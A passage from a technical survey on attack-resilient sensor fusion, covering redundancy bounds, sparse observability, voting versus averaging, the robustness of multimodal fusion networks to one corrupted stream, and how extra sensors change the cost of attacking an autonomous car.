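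The number of sensors needed to tolerate f failures depends on how they fail. If every failure can be detected, f + 1 sensors are enough. If failures can go undetected, the fused interval from n sensors still contains the true value for any f below n, but an attacker can make it arbitrarily wide when half or more of the sensors are faulty. With two sensors and one possible fault, for example, the interval covers both readings, however far apart they are.

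With 2f + 1 sensors, every point the fusion keeps lies in at least one intact interval, so the result stays within the range of the intact readings. It can still be wider than every intact interval. If intact sensors read 20–24 m and 22–26 m and a faulty one reads 0–100 m, the fused interval is 20–26 m. Marzullo shows that 3f + 1 sensors prevent this. Adding a fourth sensor that reads 21–25 m narrows the fused interval to 21–25 m, which is no wider than an intact reading.

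### When sensors measure different things

Counting copies assumes that every sensor measures the same quantity. For sensors that measure different ones, control theorists have an exact condition. They describe a system by its state x, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, which changes from one time step to the next:

x(t+1) = A x(t), with readings y(t) = C x(t) + a(t).

The matrix A describes the system's motion, and each row of C describes what one sensor measures. The vector a(t) is the attack, which can take any value at up to k sensors and is zero at the rest. The attacked sensors stay the same over time. A group of sensors makes the state observable if their measurements over time, without noise or attack, determine the state.

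Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system s-sparse observable if it stays observable after any s sensors are removed. They proved that one can recover the state despite k attacked sensors if and only if the system is 2k-sparse observable.

Both directions of the proof use the two worlds. Suppose both worlds produce the same readings, each with at most k attacked sensors. Leaving out every sensor attacked in either world removes at most 2k sensors. The rest are intact in both worlds and give the same readings. If those sensors determine the state, it must be the same in both worlds.

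Conversely, suppose that after removing a certain set of 2k sensors, the rest cannot distinguish state x from state x′. Divide those 2k sensors into two halves. In one world the true state is x, and the attacker makes the first half show what x′ would produce. In the other world the true state is x′, and the attacker makes the second half show what x would produce. Every sensor reads the same in both worlds.

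The theorem applies even when no two sensors measure the same quantity. Suppose four sensors observe a fixed point (u, v) and measure u, v, u + v and u − v. Any two readings determine the point, so the system can lose any two sensors or correct one corrupted reading. If the point is (1, 2), the readings should be 1, 2, 3 and −1. If an attacker changes the first to 5, the point (1, 2) still fits the other three readings, and no other point fits more than two. With sensors that measure only u or v, the same protection would take six sensors, three for each coordinate.

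An attacker who controls k sensors defeats every method if k is half the total or more, because removing 2k sensors then leaves none. The attacker can make half the sensors' readings match one state and the other half match another. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) explains that adding sensors or observing for longer doesn't help unless something limits how many sensors the attacker controls. Each extra reading adds one equation but also one unknown, the amount by which the attacker may have altered that reading.

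Detection again needs half as much redundancy as correction. Lee, Shim and Eun show in *On Redundant Observability* (2018) that a system can detect k attacked sensors exactly when it stays observable after any k sensors are removed. The doubling for correction also applies to actuators, the motors and valves that carry out commands. Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues prove in *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) that recovering the state despite r attacked actuators and s attacked sensors requires enough redundancy for 2r actuators and 2s sensors. They also note that finding the state is NP-hard, so computation time can grow very quickly with the number of sensors.

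### Counting votes per fact

A car may have ten sensors that detect an obstacle, but only one of them, the camera, registers the colour of a traffic light. The car can then correct for up to four corrupted sensors when detecting the obstacle, but it cannot detect a corrupted camera reading of the light's colour. The other nine sensors are intact but irrelevant to the colour, much like sensor 1 in the example from Mishra and colleagues.

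Overlap between every pair of streams is also not enough to correct a corrupted one. Suppose the answer consists of three independent bits, a, b and c. Stream 1 carries a and b, stream 2 carries b and c, and stream 3 carries a and c. Any two streams determine the whole answer, so it can still be recovered if one is lost. But if stream 1 reads a = 1 and stream 3 reads a = 0, either could be the corrupted one, and stream 2 carries no evidence about a. To correct one corruption among three streams, each stream must be able to supply the whole answer alone. In a car with a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, the LiDAR and the radar would each have to detect the colour of a traffic light.

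*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect in a simulated moving vehicle. Eight sensors measure the vehicle's position and speed in two directions, x and y, with two sensors for each of the four values. All four values start at 1. The attacker controls one sensor each for x-position, x-speed and y-position, and feeds them readings consistent with a vehicle that started with those three values at 2 and its y-speed at 1.

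Although five of the eight sensors are intact, four starting states could explain the readings if at most three sensors are attacked. The x-position and x-speed are either both 1 or both 2, and the y-position can be 1 or 2 in each case. The readings don't determine which of the four states is true, but the y-speed must be 1 because all four states share that value. The attacker controls neither of the sensors that measure y-speed.

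A follow-up, *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025), counts votes separately for each independent part of the system's motion. If at least q + 1 sensors observe a part and at most s of them are under attack, the true value receives at least q + 1 − s votes. The algorithm keeps every value with at least that many votes, so it doesn't have to test every combination of sensors across the whole system.

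### What noise changes

Noisy sensors can disagree even when none is under attack, so Mishra and colleagues replace exact agreement with a statistical test. They run a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing state through noisy readings, on every group of p − k sensors out of p. They check whether each group's readings differ from its own estimate by no more than ordinary noise would explain. In one simulation with five sensors, two of them under attack, the intact group was the only one of the ten possible groups of three to pass.

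A group that passes may still include attacked sensors, but if the system is 2k-sparse observable, the group's intact sensors are enough to determine the state, and the group's estimate must fit their readings to pass. If the test runs for long enough, the average squared error is almost certainly at most slightly above what the worst group of p − k intact sensors would give. Even an estimator that knew which sensors were under attack could not guarantee a lower error than that worst group gives, because the attacker can blank the readings of the attacked sensors. Over a long enough period, then, corrupting sensors need do little more harm than a known loss of the same sensors. This assumes that the attacker keeps to the same sensors and cannot predict the noise in the intact ones.

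*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) applies a similar idea to readings from a single moment. It chooses the N − q of N sensors whose readings agree best, where q is the largest number under attack. If N is greater than 2q, every group of N − q sensors includes at least one intact sensor, so when the group's readings agree closely, their average is close to an intact sensor's reading.

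A single yes-or-no decision gives noise no time to average out. Suppose three streams are each right 90% of the time and make their errors independently. A majority vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

If one stream is lost and the system can identify it, the other two agree on the right answer 81% of the time and disagree 18% of the time. Choosing between them at random when they disagree gives an accuracy of 81% + 9% = 90%, the same as one stream alone.

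If an attacker makes one stream always wrong and the system keeps taking a majority vote, the result is correct only when both intact streams are right, which happens 81% of the time. This is less accurate than using a single intact stream. The nine-point gap between loss and corruption comes entirely from the 18% of cases in which the intact streams disagree. After a known loss, the system picks between them at random and is right in half of these cases, but under attack it is wrong in all of them because the altered stream always gives the wrong answer a majority.

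No other rule can guarantee more than 81% accuracy against an attacker who corrupts a randomly chosen stream and can see the truth and the other two readings. This attacker can always force a two-to-one split in which the majority is right only if both intact streams are right.

More streams narrow the gap:

| Independent streams, each 90% right | All intact | One known to be lost | One always wrong |
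|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.2% | 90.0% | 81.0% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 99.1% | 98.4% |

Independent errors make a majority vote more accurate when all the streams are intact, but with three streams they also let an attacker who controls one decide the vote whenever the other two disagree. If the three streams made exactly the same mistakes, the two intact streams would never disagree, so the vote would be right 90% of the time with or without an attack on the third. Compared with independent errors, that is 7.2 points less accurate when all the streams are intact and 9 points more accurate under attack. This calculation assumes that the attacker can reach only one sensor. A single object that misleads all the sensors at once would defeat the vote.

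### Ways to break the tie

The two-worlds argument assumes that the attacker can make a stream show anything and that every stream is equally open to attack. If either assumption fails, a system with only two copies can do better than chance.

One way to tolerate a corrupted sensor without identifying it is to limit the size of the attack. If an attacker can shift the reading of one of two exact distance sensors by at most 2 m, the average of the two readings is off by at most 1 m. *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues, 2024) measures a system's robustness by how much safety an attack of limited size can take away.

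An alarm that sounds when sensors disagree can limit how far an attacker can push an estimate undetected. Lee and colleagues calculate this limit. For two sensors that measure the same distance to within 10 cm, their formula gives about 24 cm, because a larger shift would make the readings disagree by more than noise could explain. But the alarm does not show which sensor is wrong, so neither can outvote the other.

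If an attacker cannot reach a sensor, the system can use that sensor's readings for whatever it measures, without needing a majority of sensors to agree. Even occasional trusted readings help. In *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), the system authenticates its sensor data only at certain moments, and the attacker knows when. Even if the attacker can alter the data from every sensor at all other times, either the error in the estimated state stays bounded or the attack becomes detectable. However, authentication protects data only on the way from the sensor to the computer, so it does not protect against a false image that someone puts in front of the lens.

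Prior knowledge can raise accuracy without helping to detect obstacles. If the road is clear 90% of the time and the attacker flips a randomly chosen copy, the readings carry no evidence, and the best rule is to always answer "clear". This rule is right 90% of the time but misses every obstacle.

Knowledge of how the system moves is more useful. In Marzullo's example of a train on a track, the control program has the train's starting position and the commands the train has received, so it can calculate where the train must be. Marzullo treats this calculation as another sensor. It starts out very accurate and can reveal some faulty track sensors, but it is only as accurate as the model of the train it relies on.

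Comparing readings over time can also help identify the corrupted sensor. If one of two sensors suddenly jumps from 50 m to 30 m, faster than any car could move, a validation gate rejects its reading. An attacker can avoid this by shifting the readings slowly away from the truth, or by simulating a consistent false history from the start, as in the vehicle example. *Sparsity in control problems* shows that even an attack that never changes can stay hidden when part of the state is constant. A position sensor with a fixed error of 5 m produces the same record as an accurate sensor on a car parked 5 m away. Marzullo points out that faults may also move from sensor to sensor, in which case his limit f must cover every sensor that fails while one set of readings is collected.

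Networks trained to detect which stream is inconsistent with the others use regularities of this kind, and they also need something that distinguishes the two cases.

### What it costs to give no answer

A system can also decline to answer when its streams disagree. If it has two streams that are perfect copies and an attacker can corrupt only one of them, it will never give a wrong answer, but the attacker can stop it from answering at any time.

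With noisy streams, abstaining has a price even when nobody attacks. The table uses streams that are each right 90% of the time, as before:

| Rule | Condition | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | all intact | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Majority of three | one always wrong | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| All three must agree | all intact | 72.9% | 0.1% | 27% |
| All three must agree | one always wrong | 0% | 1% | 99% |
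| Both of two must agree | both intact | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| Both of two must agree | one always wrong | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Requiring all three streams to agree, rather than a majority, cuts wrong answers under attack from 19% to 1%, but in normal use the system then gives no answer more than a quarter of the time. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 100 and no answer a penalty of 15, the average penalty per decision without an attack is 2.8 under majority rule and 4.15 when all three must agree. Under attack, the averages are 19 and 15.85. With these penalties, requiring agreement is worthwhile only if more than 30% of decisions are under attack. If the penalty for a wrong answer is more than ten times the penalty for no answer, requiring agreement gives a lower average penalty even without attacks.

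These calculations assume that stopping is safe, but it may not be in the fast lane of a motorway. Sometimes a system can keep operating by choosing an action that is safe under every possibility. In Marzullo's example, a pressure valve opens if any pressure in the fused interval exceeds the limit, so it sometimes opens needlessly.

Tan and colleagues do this for their vehicle. Their controller changes the planned command as little as possible while meeting a safety condition for all four candidate states. In the simulation, both the true trajectory and the attacker's false one stayed within the safety limits. The guarantee holds only while a single command satisfies the condition for every candidate, and such a command is harder to find when the attacker can create more candidates.

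All of these measures start only when sensors disagree, and a false traffic-light colour causes no disagreement in a car with only one camera. With a second camera that the attacker cannot reach, the car could detect the conflict and stop. A third such camera would let it identify the true colour by majority vote.

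## How a fusion model must weight shared evidence to benefit from it

Most fusion networks combine their streams using weights learned in training, rather than by majority vote. Those weights can leave a system vulnerable to a fault in one stream even when another stream carries the same evidence. Kim and Ghosh (2019) demonstrated this in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* with a linear model small enough to solve by hand.

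### Many weightings fit clean data equally well

The quantity to predict, y, has three hidden parts:

y = β1 z1 + β2 z2 + β3 z3

Only stream 1 records z1, only stream 2 records z2, and both record z3. For a camera and a LiDAR, Kim and Ghosh suggest thinking of z1 as colour, z2 as depth, and z3 as whatever marks something out as an object. The fusion model is a weighted sum of everything the two streams record:

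f = (β1 z1 + g1 z3) + (β2 z2 + g2 z3)

The model predicts y exactly whenever its weights on the shared part, g1 in stream 1 and g2 in stream 2, sum to β3. If β3 is 2, the weights can be equal (1 and 1), rely entirely on stream 2 (0 and 2), or even be 5 and −3. All of these fit clean data perfectly, so the training loss does not favor any of them.

The split then depends on the training method. Gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts each weight in small steps that reduce the loss. Since g1 and g2 multiply the same number, they get the same adjustment at every step, and the difference between them never changes. If both start at zero, they stay equal. Kim and Ghosh mention in a footnote that the usual least-squares solution is also an even split, so the lopsided split that motivates their paper is possible, but plain linear regression would not produce it.

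Small changes can upset that balance. If stream 1 records z3 in units that make its numbers three times as large, gradient descent from zero gives that stream nine times as much of the shared weight. The split also depends on the network's architecture. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, describes some linear networks that favour weights of small overall length, which here means an even split, and others that favour few nonzero weights, which can leave z3 to a single stream. In larger multimodal networks, according to *Adaptive Redundancy Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Refinement* (2025), the stream that reduces the loss fastest gains fusion weight, and the weaker stream then gets less of the training signal.

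### The best split under noise

Suppose random noise hits one stream. Each number in that stream gets an independent error with mean zero and variance σ². Noise in stream 1 disturbs z1 and that stream's copy of z3, but leaves the copy in stream 2 alone. The expected squared errors are

- noise in stream 1: σ²(β1² + g1²)
- noise in stream 2: σ²(β2² + g2²)

Kim and Ghosh call the larger of these the MaxSSN loss, for "maximum single source noise", and look for the split that makes it as small as possible while keeping clean predictions exact. Moving shared weight to stream 1 raises the first error and lowers the second, so the best split makes them equal if it can:

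β1² + g1² = β2² + (β3 − g1)²

g1 = (β3/2) · (1 + (β2² − β1²)/β3²)

The main text of the paper leaves out the factor β3 in this solution, but the appendix has it. Taking β3 as positive, there are three cases:

- If the formula gives a g1 between 0 and β3, that is the best split.
- If β1² is at least β2² + β3², noise in stream 1 does at least as much harm as noise in stream 2 even when stream 1 supplies none of the shared part. The best choice is g1 = 0, and the loss is σ²β1².
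- If β2² is at least β1² + β3², the same reasoning gives g2 = 0 and a loss of σ²β2².

The table works through some values, with errors in units of σ².

| β1, β2, β3 | g1, g2 | Noise in stream 1 | Noise in stream 2 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1 (best) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0, 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 2, 1, 2 | 0.25, 1.75 (best) | 4.06 | 4.06 | 4.06 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
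| 3, 1, 2 | 0, 2 (best) | 9 | 5 | 9 |

The errors in the second row are exactly what they would be if stream 1 had never recorded z3. The data overlap as much as in the first row, but the model gets no benefit from the overlap, and its worst error is two and a half times as large.

In the last row, the model takes all the shared evidence from stream 2. The remaining loss of 9 comes entirely from z1, which only stream 1 records, so no split of the shared evidence can reduce it. This limit resembles the information ceiling, but it applies to a model with fixed weights that must stay exact on clean data.

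Adding noise to all streams at once during training is a common way to make models robust, but it doesn't produce these solutions. It minimises β1² + β2² + g1² + g2², which is smallest at the even split, whatever β1 and β2 are. That split is ideal in the first row but wrong in the other two examples.

A model that could identify the noisy stream could do better than any fixed split. With weights 1, 1 and 2, it could read z3 from the clean stream and cut the error from 2σ² to σ² or less. Confidence does not reliably identify the noisy stream, because a faulty stream can still produce confident predictions. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) reports a late-fusion system on Reddit data that was wrong 45.0% of the time when its text stream failed, compared with 29.4% for the best single stream. Weighting by confidence left the error at 45.0%. Weighting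 by an estimate of each stream's competence lowered it to 30.9%, but did not help on a second dataset, where the error stayed near 48%, compared with 34.5% for the best single stream.

### When an attacker chooses the errors

The appendix to Kim and Ghosh replaces random noise with an attacker. The model now answers a yes-or-no question by the sign of f, and the attacker may shift every number in one stream by up to ε. The most harmful attack pushes each number in whichever direction hurts, so it moves the score towards the wrong answer by

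- ε(|β1| + |g1|) through stream 1
- ε(|β2| + |g2|) through stream 2

The weights add up directly because an attacker's shifts all push the score in the same direction, whereas random errors partly cancel. With β1 = β2 = 1 and β3 = 2, an attack on one stream can shift the score by at most 2ε if the model draws the shared evidence equally from both streams, or 3ε if it draws it all from stream 2. Suppose the score is 2.5 in favour of the right answer and ε is 1. With the equal split, the worst attack on either stream leaves the score at 0.5, so the answer is still right. If stream 2 supplies all the shared evidence, the worst attack on it lowers the score to −0.5, making the answer wrong.

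The algebra doesn't support Kim and Ghosh's further conclusion that, when the two unique parts are fairly well balanced, training against attacks on all streams at once protects against single-stream attacks as well as training for them specifically. An attack on both streams moves the score by ε(|β1| + |β2| + |g1| + |g2|), which is 4ε for the even split, the lopsided one, and every split between. Training against it therefore does not favor any of these splits, and neither does clean training. The appendix treats them all as optimal against single-stream attacks as well, but its conditions require the two single-stream shifts to be equal, and here only the even split meets them. Training against joint attacks can produce that split, but its objective does not favor it over the others.

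### A test on a car detector

For a realistic test, Kim and Ghosh used KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, and AVOD, a network that locates cars in three dimensions from camera images and LiDAR and fuses the two by averaging their features. They added Gaussian noise to one sensor at a time. Its standard deviation was about 191 for pixel values, which range from 0 to 255, and 0.15 metres for the coordinates of LiDAR points.

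One version of the network trained only on clean data, and a second also trained on scenes with noise in both sensors. A third minimised the MaxSSN loss by adding noise to each sensor separately on every second step and learning from whichever case did more damage. The scores are average precision, out of 100, which is higher when the network finds more of the cars with fewer false alarms. "Worst" is the score with noise in the sensor where it does more damage.

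| Training | Easy, clean | Easy, worst | Moderate, clean | Moderate, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 76.4 | 47.4 | 72.7 | 41.8 |
| Noise in both sensors | 76.0 | 61.5 | 66.7 | 52.7 |
| Noise in one sensor at a time | 76.3 | 71.7 | 67.1 | 62.1 |

On the easy scenes, the third method recovered most of the performance lost to noise, with almost no loss on clean data. It also reduced the gap between the two sensors from 26.7 points to 3.7. On the moderate scenes, however, the clean score fell by 5.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the method preserves the original performance.

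It is unclear how much of the gain came from a better split of shared evidence. Retraining the whole network worked better than retraining only the fusion layers, so the network may simply have learned features that filter out noise. It had also trained on the kind of noise used in the test. When both sensors were noisy, the version trained with noise in one sensor at a time scored 69.3 on easy scenes, while the version trained with noise in both at once scored 61.3. The linear model would not predict this result.

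The method of merging features also mattered. Kim and Ghosh replaced the average with a layer that learns which features to mix from each sensor. With training on clean data alone, this change raised the worst score on easy scenes from 47.4 to 62.0, but the clean score on moderate scenes dropped to 67.7.

These results date from 2019, but researchers still use the basic method. *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation* (2026) trains a system for aiming radio beams by degrading or blanking one of its input streams at a time. Some models are also still more sensitive to noise in one stream than in another. In *Countering Multi-modal Representation Collapse through Rank-targeted Fusion* (2025), a model that anticipates people's actions lost accuracy sharply under noise in its depth stream until the researchers changed its fusion layer. *MER-DG* (2026) found that training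 the video and audio encoders to predict better on their own also reduces the damage from noise in one of them.

### Averaging is not voting

Weighting sensors evenly limits the harm from noise of a given size, but it doesn't protect against a sensor that can report any value. Suppose a system estimates a distance by averaging three sensors. Two intact sensors read 20 m and 21 m, and an attacker who controls the third wants the system to output 100 m. The attacker can do this by making the third sensor read 259 m, since (20 + 21 + 259)/3 = 100.

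The same attack works on any weighted sum. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), which studies learning spread over many computers, some of them faulty, proves that one bad input can force a weighted sum to any value if its weight isn't zero. An attacker can choose the bad input by subtracting the weighted sum of the other inputs from the desired value, then dividing by the bad input's weight. Setting that weight to zero would stop the attack, but the system would need to know which input is bad.

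The median of 20, 21 and 259 is 21. Whatever the third sensor reads, the median stays between 20 and 21, so the attacker can move it only within the range of the intact readings. The median needs at least 2k + 1 inputs to withstand k bad ones, and *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves the same minimum for any rule with the paper's kind of robustness guarantee. With two streams, the median equals the mean and gives no protection.

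*Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) compares the median with the mean for combining overlapping predictions in simulated robot control. The robot's network predicts several steps ahead each time it runs, so each moment is usually covered by seven or eight predictions, which the standard method averages. In 53,704 moments when an attack had corrupted some of the predictions but fewer than half, the median always stayed within the range of the intact ones, while the mean fell outside it in 81–93% of cases. In the most favourable setting, switching to the median raised the success rate from 33.5% to 67.5%.

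The protection ended abruptly when exactly half the predictions were bad, with the median leaving the intact range 71–84% of the time. A shift common to all the predictions also moves their mean or median by the same amount. Even within the intact range, an attacker can do some harm. On one task, the robot succeeded 83.5% of the time when the median was pushed as far as possible at each moment, but 65.0% when it was pushed steadily in one direction. All these predictions came from one network at different times. Jiang expects the argument to apply to several cameras but didn't test it.

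For classification, *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) describes averaging the streams' outputs as "soft voting". Unlike in an ordinary vote, one stream can outweigh all the others, because networks usually average logits, the raw scores they compute before converting them to probabilities, and a logit can be any size. If two intact streams each give +4 for "blocked" and a corrupted one gives −9, the total is −1 and the system answers "clear". Averaging probabilities instead caps each stream's influence, but if the corrupted stream gives "blocked" a probability of 0%, the system still answers "clear" unless the two intact streams average more than 75%.

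The median also has drawbacks. If the errors of three intact sensors follow a normal distribution, the variance of their median is about 35% higher than that of their mean. More seriously, the median discards information that only one sensor provides. Suppose a car has a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, and the camera gives +6 for a red light. The other two cannot detect colour and give 0. The mean is +2, so the car classifies the light as red, but the median is 0 whatever value the camera gives.

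A median, like a majority vote, works only for information that at least three streams carry, and it is hard to tell which features inside a network represent such shared information. Kim and Ghosh also raise this objection to averaging features, since features at the same position in two streams' lists do not necessarily represent the same thing.

### How far an attacker must push

If the attacker can change a stream only a little, a weighted sum can be safe, and one can calculate a distance within which no attack succeeds. Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*, derive such a robustness radius for late fusion of two streams, where the fused logits are a weighted average of each stream's own logits:

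R ≥ (w1 ξ1 + w2 ξ2) / √((w1 τ1)² + (w2 τ2)²)

R is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared changes) of the smallest change to the inputs that brings the model to the point of switching answers. The weights w1 and w2 add up to 1. The margin ξ1 is stream 1's logit for the right answer minus its logit for the closest wrong one, so it is positive when the right answer has the higher logit. The sensitivity τ1 is the most this margin can change per unit of change in the stream.

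To switch the answer, an attacker must reduce the fused margin, w1 ξ1 + w2 ξ2, to zero. Changing stream 1 by a distance d1 reduces the margin by at most w1 τ1 d1, and changing stream 2 by d2 reduces it by at most w2 τ2 d2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of total size √(d1² + d2²) reduces the margin by at most that size times the denominator, √(w1² τ1² + w2² τ2²).

The formula extends a bound from Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, for networks that feed both streams' features into one linear classifier:

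R ≥ (c1 ζ1 + c2 ζ2 + b) / √((c1 τ1)² + (c2 τ2)²)

Here ζ1 is the distance of stream 1's features from the boundary between the two answers, τ1 is the sensitivity of that distance, c1 measures how strongly the classifier weights it, and b is a constant. If the attacker can change only stream 1, Yang and colleagues show that the denominator shrinks to c1 τ1. In the notation for late fusion, the corresponding radius is

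(w1 ξ1 + w2 ξ2) / (w1 τ1)

For example, suppose stream 1 is more decisive but also more fragile than stream 2, with ξ1 = 4 and τ1 = 4, while ξ2 = 2 and τ2 = 1.

| w1, w2 | Fused margin | Radius, both streams | Radius, stream 1 only | Radius, stream 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 18 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.46 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.12 | 3 | 3 |

Relying on the decisive stream gives the largest margin but the smallest radius. Alone, stream 1 would be safe up to a distance of ξ1/τ1 = 1 and stream 2 up to ξ2/τ2 = 2. Weighting each stream in inverse proportion to its sensitivity, as in the last row, guarantees safety against an attack on either stream up to the sum of those distances. No other weights give a larger guarantee against an attacker who picks the more vulnerable stream.

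### Where overlap enters the formula

When an attacker changes stream 1, the term w2 ξ2 is the evidence in stream 2 that the attack has to overcome. It is positive only if stream 2 also distinguishes the right answer from that particular wrong one.

Suppose there is an obstacle ahead and the light is red. Against the wrong answer "clear road, red light", the camera and the LiDAR both have positive margins, so the LiDAR makes an attack on the camera harder. Against "obstacle, green light", the LiDAR's margin is zero, so the radius for an attack on the camera is ξ1/τ1, the same as for the camera alone. A full guarantee must use the smallest radius over all wrong answers, because the wrong answer with the closest score may not be the easiest to reach. The light's color, which only the camera detects, can therefore limit the robustness of the whole system.

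The same rule applies to the linear model. Its sensitivity to changes in stream 1 is √(β1² + g1²), the square root of the noise loss when σ is 1. With a score of 2.5, unshared weights of 1 and 1, and a shared weight of 2, an even split gives each stream a radius of 1.77, meaning the answer stays right for any change up to that size in that stream. Giving all the shared weight to stream 2 cuts that stream's radius to 1.12. Since the clean score doesn't depend on the split, the split that minimises the MaxSSN loss also maximises the smaller radius.

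A margin in a stream reflects what a particular network has learned, not how much information the stream carries, so a network may have a tiny margin in a stream with plenty of evidence. Yang and colleagues argue that this happens when training favors one stream, because the network then gives that stream a larger weight and learns little from the other, whose margin stays small. On a dataset of videos with sound, the accuracy of a network trained in the ordinary way fell from 64.3% to 61.6% under an attack on the pictures and to 11.0% under an equally large attack on the sound.

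A larger margin doesn't always mean more safety. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten multiplies every margin by ten, but it also multiplies every sensitivity by ten, so the radius doesn't change. A corollary in Gong and colleagues that suggests otherwise holds if the sensitivities don't grow. Sensitivities are also difficult to find in a deep network, and an estimate that is too low makes the radius look larger than it is. Changes in different modalities are hard to compare too, because a change of size 1 in an image may be much easier or harder for an attacker to achieve than a change of size 1 in a sound recording.

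Gong and colleagues use the formula to motivate a training method in which the weaker stream learns from the stronger one which answers to rule out, without being pushed towards the right answer. This is meant to raise the weaker stream's margin without making it a copy of the stronger one. They tested the method on classifying the sentiment of posts that combine a picture with text. At a medium level of noise, ordinary late fusion was right 63.5% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the text stream alone. The new training raised late fusion's accuracy to 74.0%. The noise was random, so the experiment supports the idea of strengthening the weaker stream but doesn't test whether the radius holds against an attacker.

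## What an extra sensor does to the cost of an attack

An extra sensor may raise the cost of an attack even if it can't stop every attack. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) write in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that security mechanisms exist to raise the attacker's costs. Schechter, in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a system's security by the cost of breaking into it. For a car, attacker cost is the least effort, equipment or access needed for a successful attack.

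### Hiding an obstacle and forging one

Suppose each sensor has a price that an attacker must pay to control what it reports: 1 for the camera, 4 for the radar and 5 for the LiDAR. All three detect obstacles without error unless attacked. The car declares an obstacle when at least m of the three report one. An attack succeeds if it changes that decision, so the attacker cost is the total price of the cheapest set of sensors large enough to change it.

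To hide a real obstacle, the attacker has to silence 4 − m sensors, which leaves m − 1 reports. To forge an obstacle on an empty road, the attacker has to make m sensors report it.

| m | Cheapest way to hide | Cost of hiding | Cheapest way to forge | Cost of forging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all three | 10 | camera | 1 |
| 2 | camera and radar | 5 | camera and radar | 5 |
| 3 | camera | 1 | all three | 10 |

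Changing the threshold makes one attack harder and the other easier. With n sensors, the number an attacker must corrupt to hide an object and the number they must corrupt to forge one always add up to n + 1. Both numbers can exceed k only if n is at least 2k + 1, which is also the total number of copies needed to outvote k corrupted ones.

The prices are invented, but the camera is plausibly the cheapest sensor to attack. In a review of sensor attacks, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) found that attacks on cameras mostly use physical objects and often need no inside knowledge of the system, while attacks on LiDAR and radar tend to need signal equipment and detailed knowledge. That supports the order of the prices but not the ratio between them.

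The best threshold depends on how much harm each attack does. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) considers both the cheapest attack that does a given amount of damage and the most damage possible on a given budget. In an earlier example, hitting an obstacle counted as 100 units of damage and an unnecessary stop as 15. With those figures, an attacker with a budget of 1 can do 15 units of damage at m = 1, none at m = 2 and 100 at m = 3. An attacker with a budget of 5 can do 15 units at m = 1 and 100 at m = 2 or m = 3. The majority vote (m = 2) is therefore the best defence against a budget of 1, and m = 1 is the best against a budget of 5. At m = 1, however, the car also brakes for every false alarm from any sensor.

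### What one more sensor buys

For a car with only a camera, both attack costs are 1. Adding radar raises one cost to 5 and leaves the other at 1, and the threshold determines which one rises. Both costs reach 5 only when the car also has LiDAR and m = 2.

In general, adding one sensor cannot increase both the number of sensors an attacker must compromise to forge an obstacle and the number needed to hide one. If the threshold stays the same or falls, an attacker who could forge an obstacle before can still do so with the same sensors. If the threshold rises, an attacker who could hide an obstacle before can still do so with the same sensors, because the new sensor adds only one report and the car now requires at least one more.

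A more sophisticated rule than voting would not avoid the trade-off. Suppose the LiDAR reports an obstacle while the camera and radar report a clear road. If a fixed rule that uses only these three reports declares an obstacle, an attacker can forge one by controlling the LiDAR, at a cost of 5. If it doesn't, an attacker can hide a real obstacle by controlling the camera and radar, also at a cost of 5. With these costs, no such rule can make both attacks cost more than 5.

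A car that relied on the LiDAR alone would also cost 5 to attack either way, so in this example the majority vote costs no more to attack than its most expensive sensor. A majority vote of three sensors costs more to attack than the most expensive one only if the two cheaper sensors together cost more than the third. If each sensor cost 5, attacking the vote would cost 10, while attacking any single sensor would cost 5.

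### When one stream or one object is enough

A fusion network can combine its inputs in a weighted sum instead of by vote, and one extreme input can then outweigh all the others. If any single stream can change the network's output, the attacker only has to corrupt the one with the lowest cost, so both attacks cost 1. Adding a camera to a LiDAR-only car then reduces the attacker's cost from 5 to 1.

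A stream can dominate only under certain conditions. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that fused satellite positioning, LiDAR and motion sensors. When the LiDAR and the motion sensors were both uncertain, satellite positioning dominated, and spoofing it was enough to take over the result. An attacker who can wait for such a moment needs only the effort required when the system is easiest to attack.

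The gain also disappears if one object can mislead every sensor. Suppose that, for a price of 2, an attacker can build an object that hides an obstacle from all three sensors, or one that looks like an obstacle to all three. Every cost above 2 then falls to 2:

| m | Hiding, sensor by sensor | Hiding, with the object | Forging, sensor by sensor | Forging, with the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
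| 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
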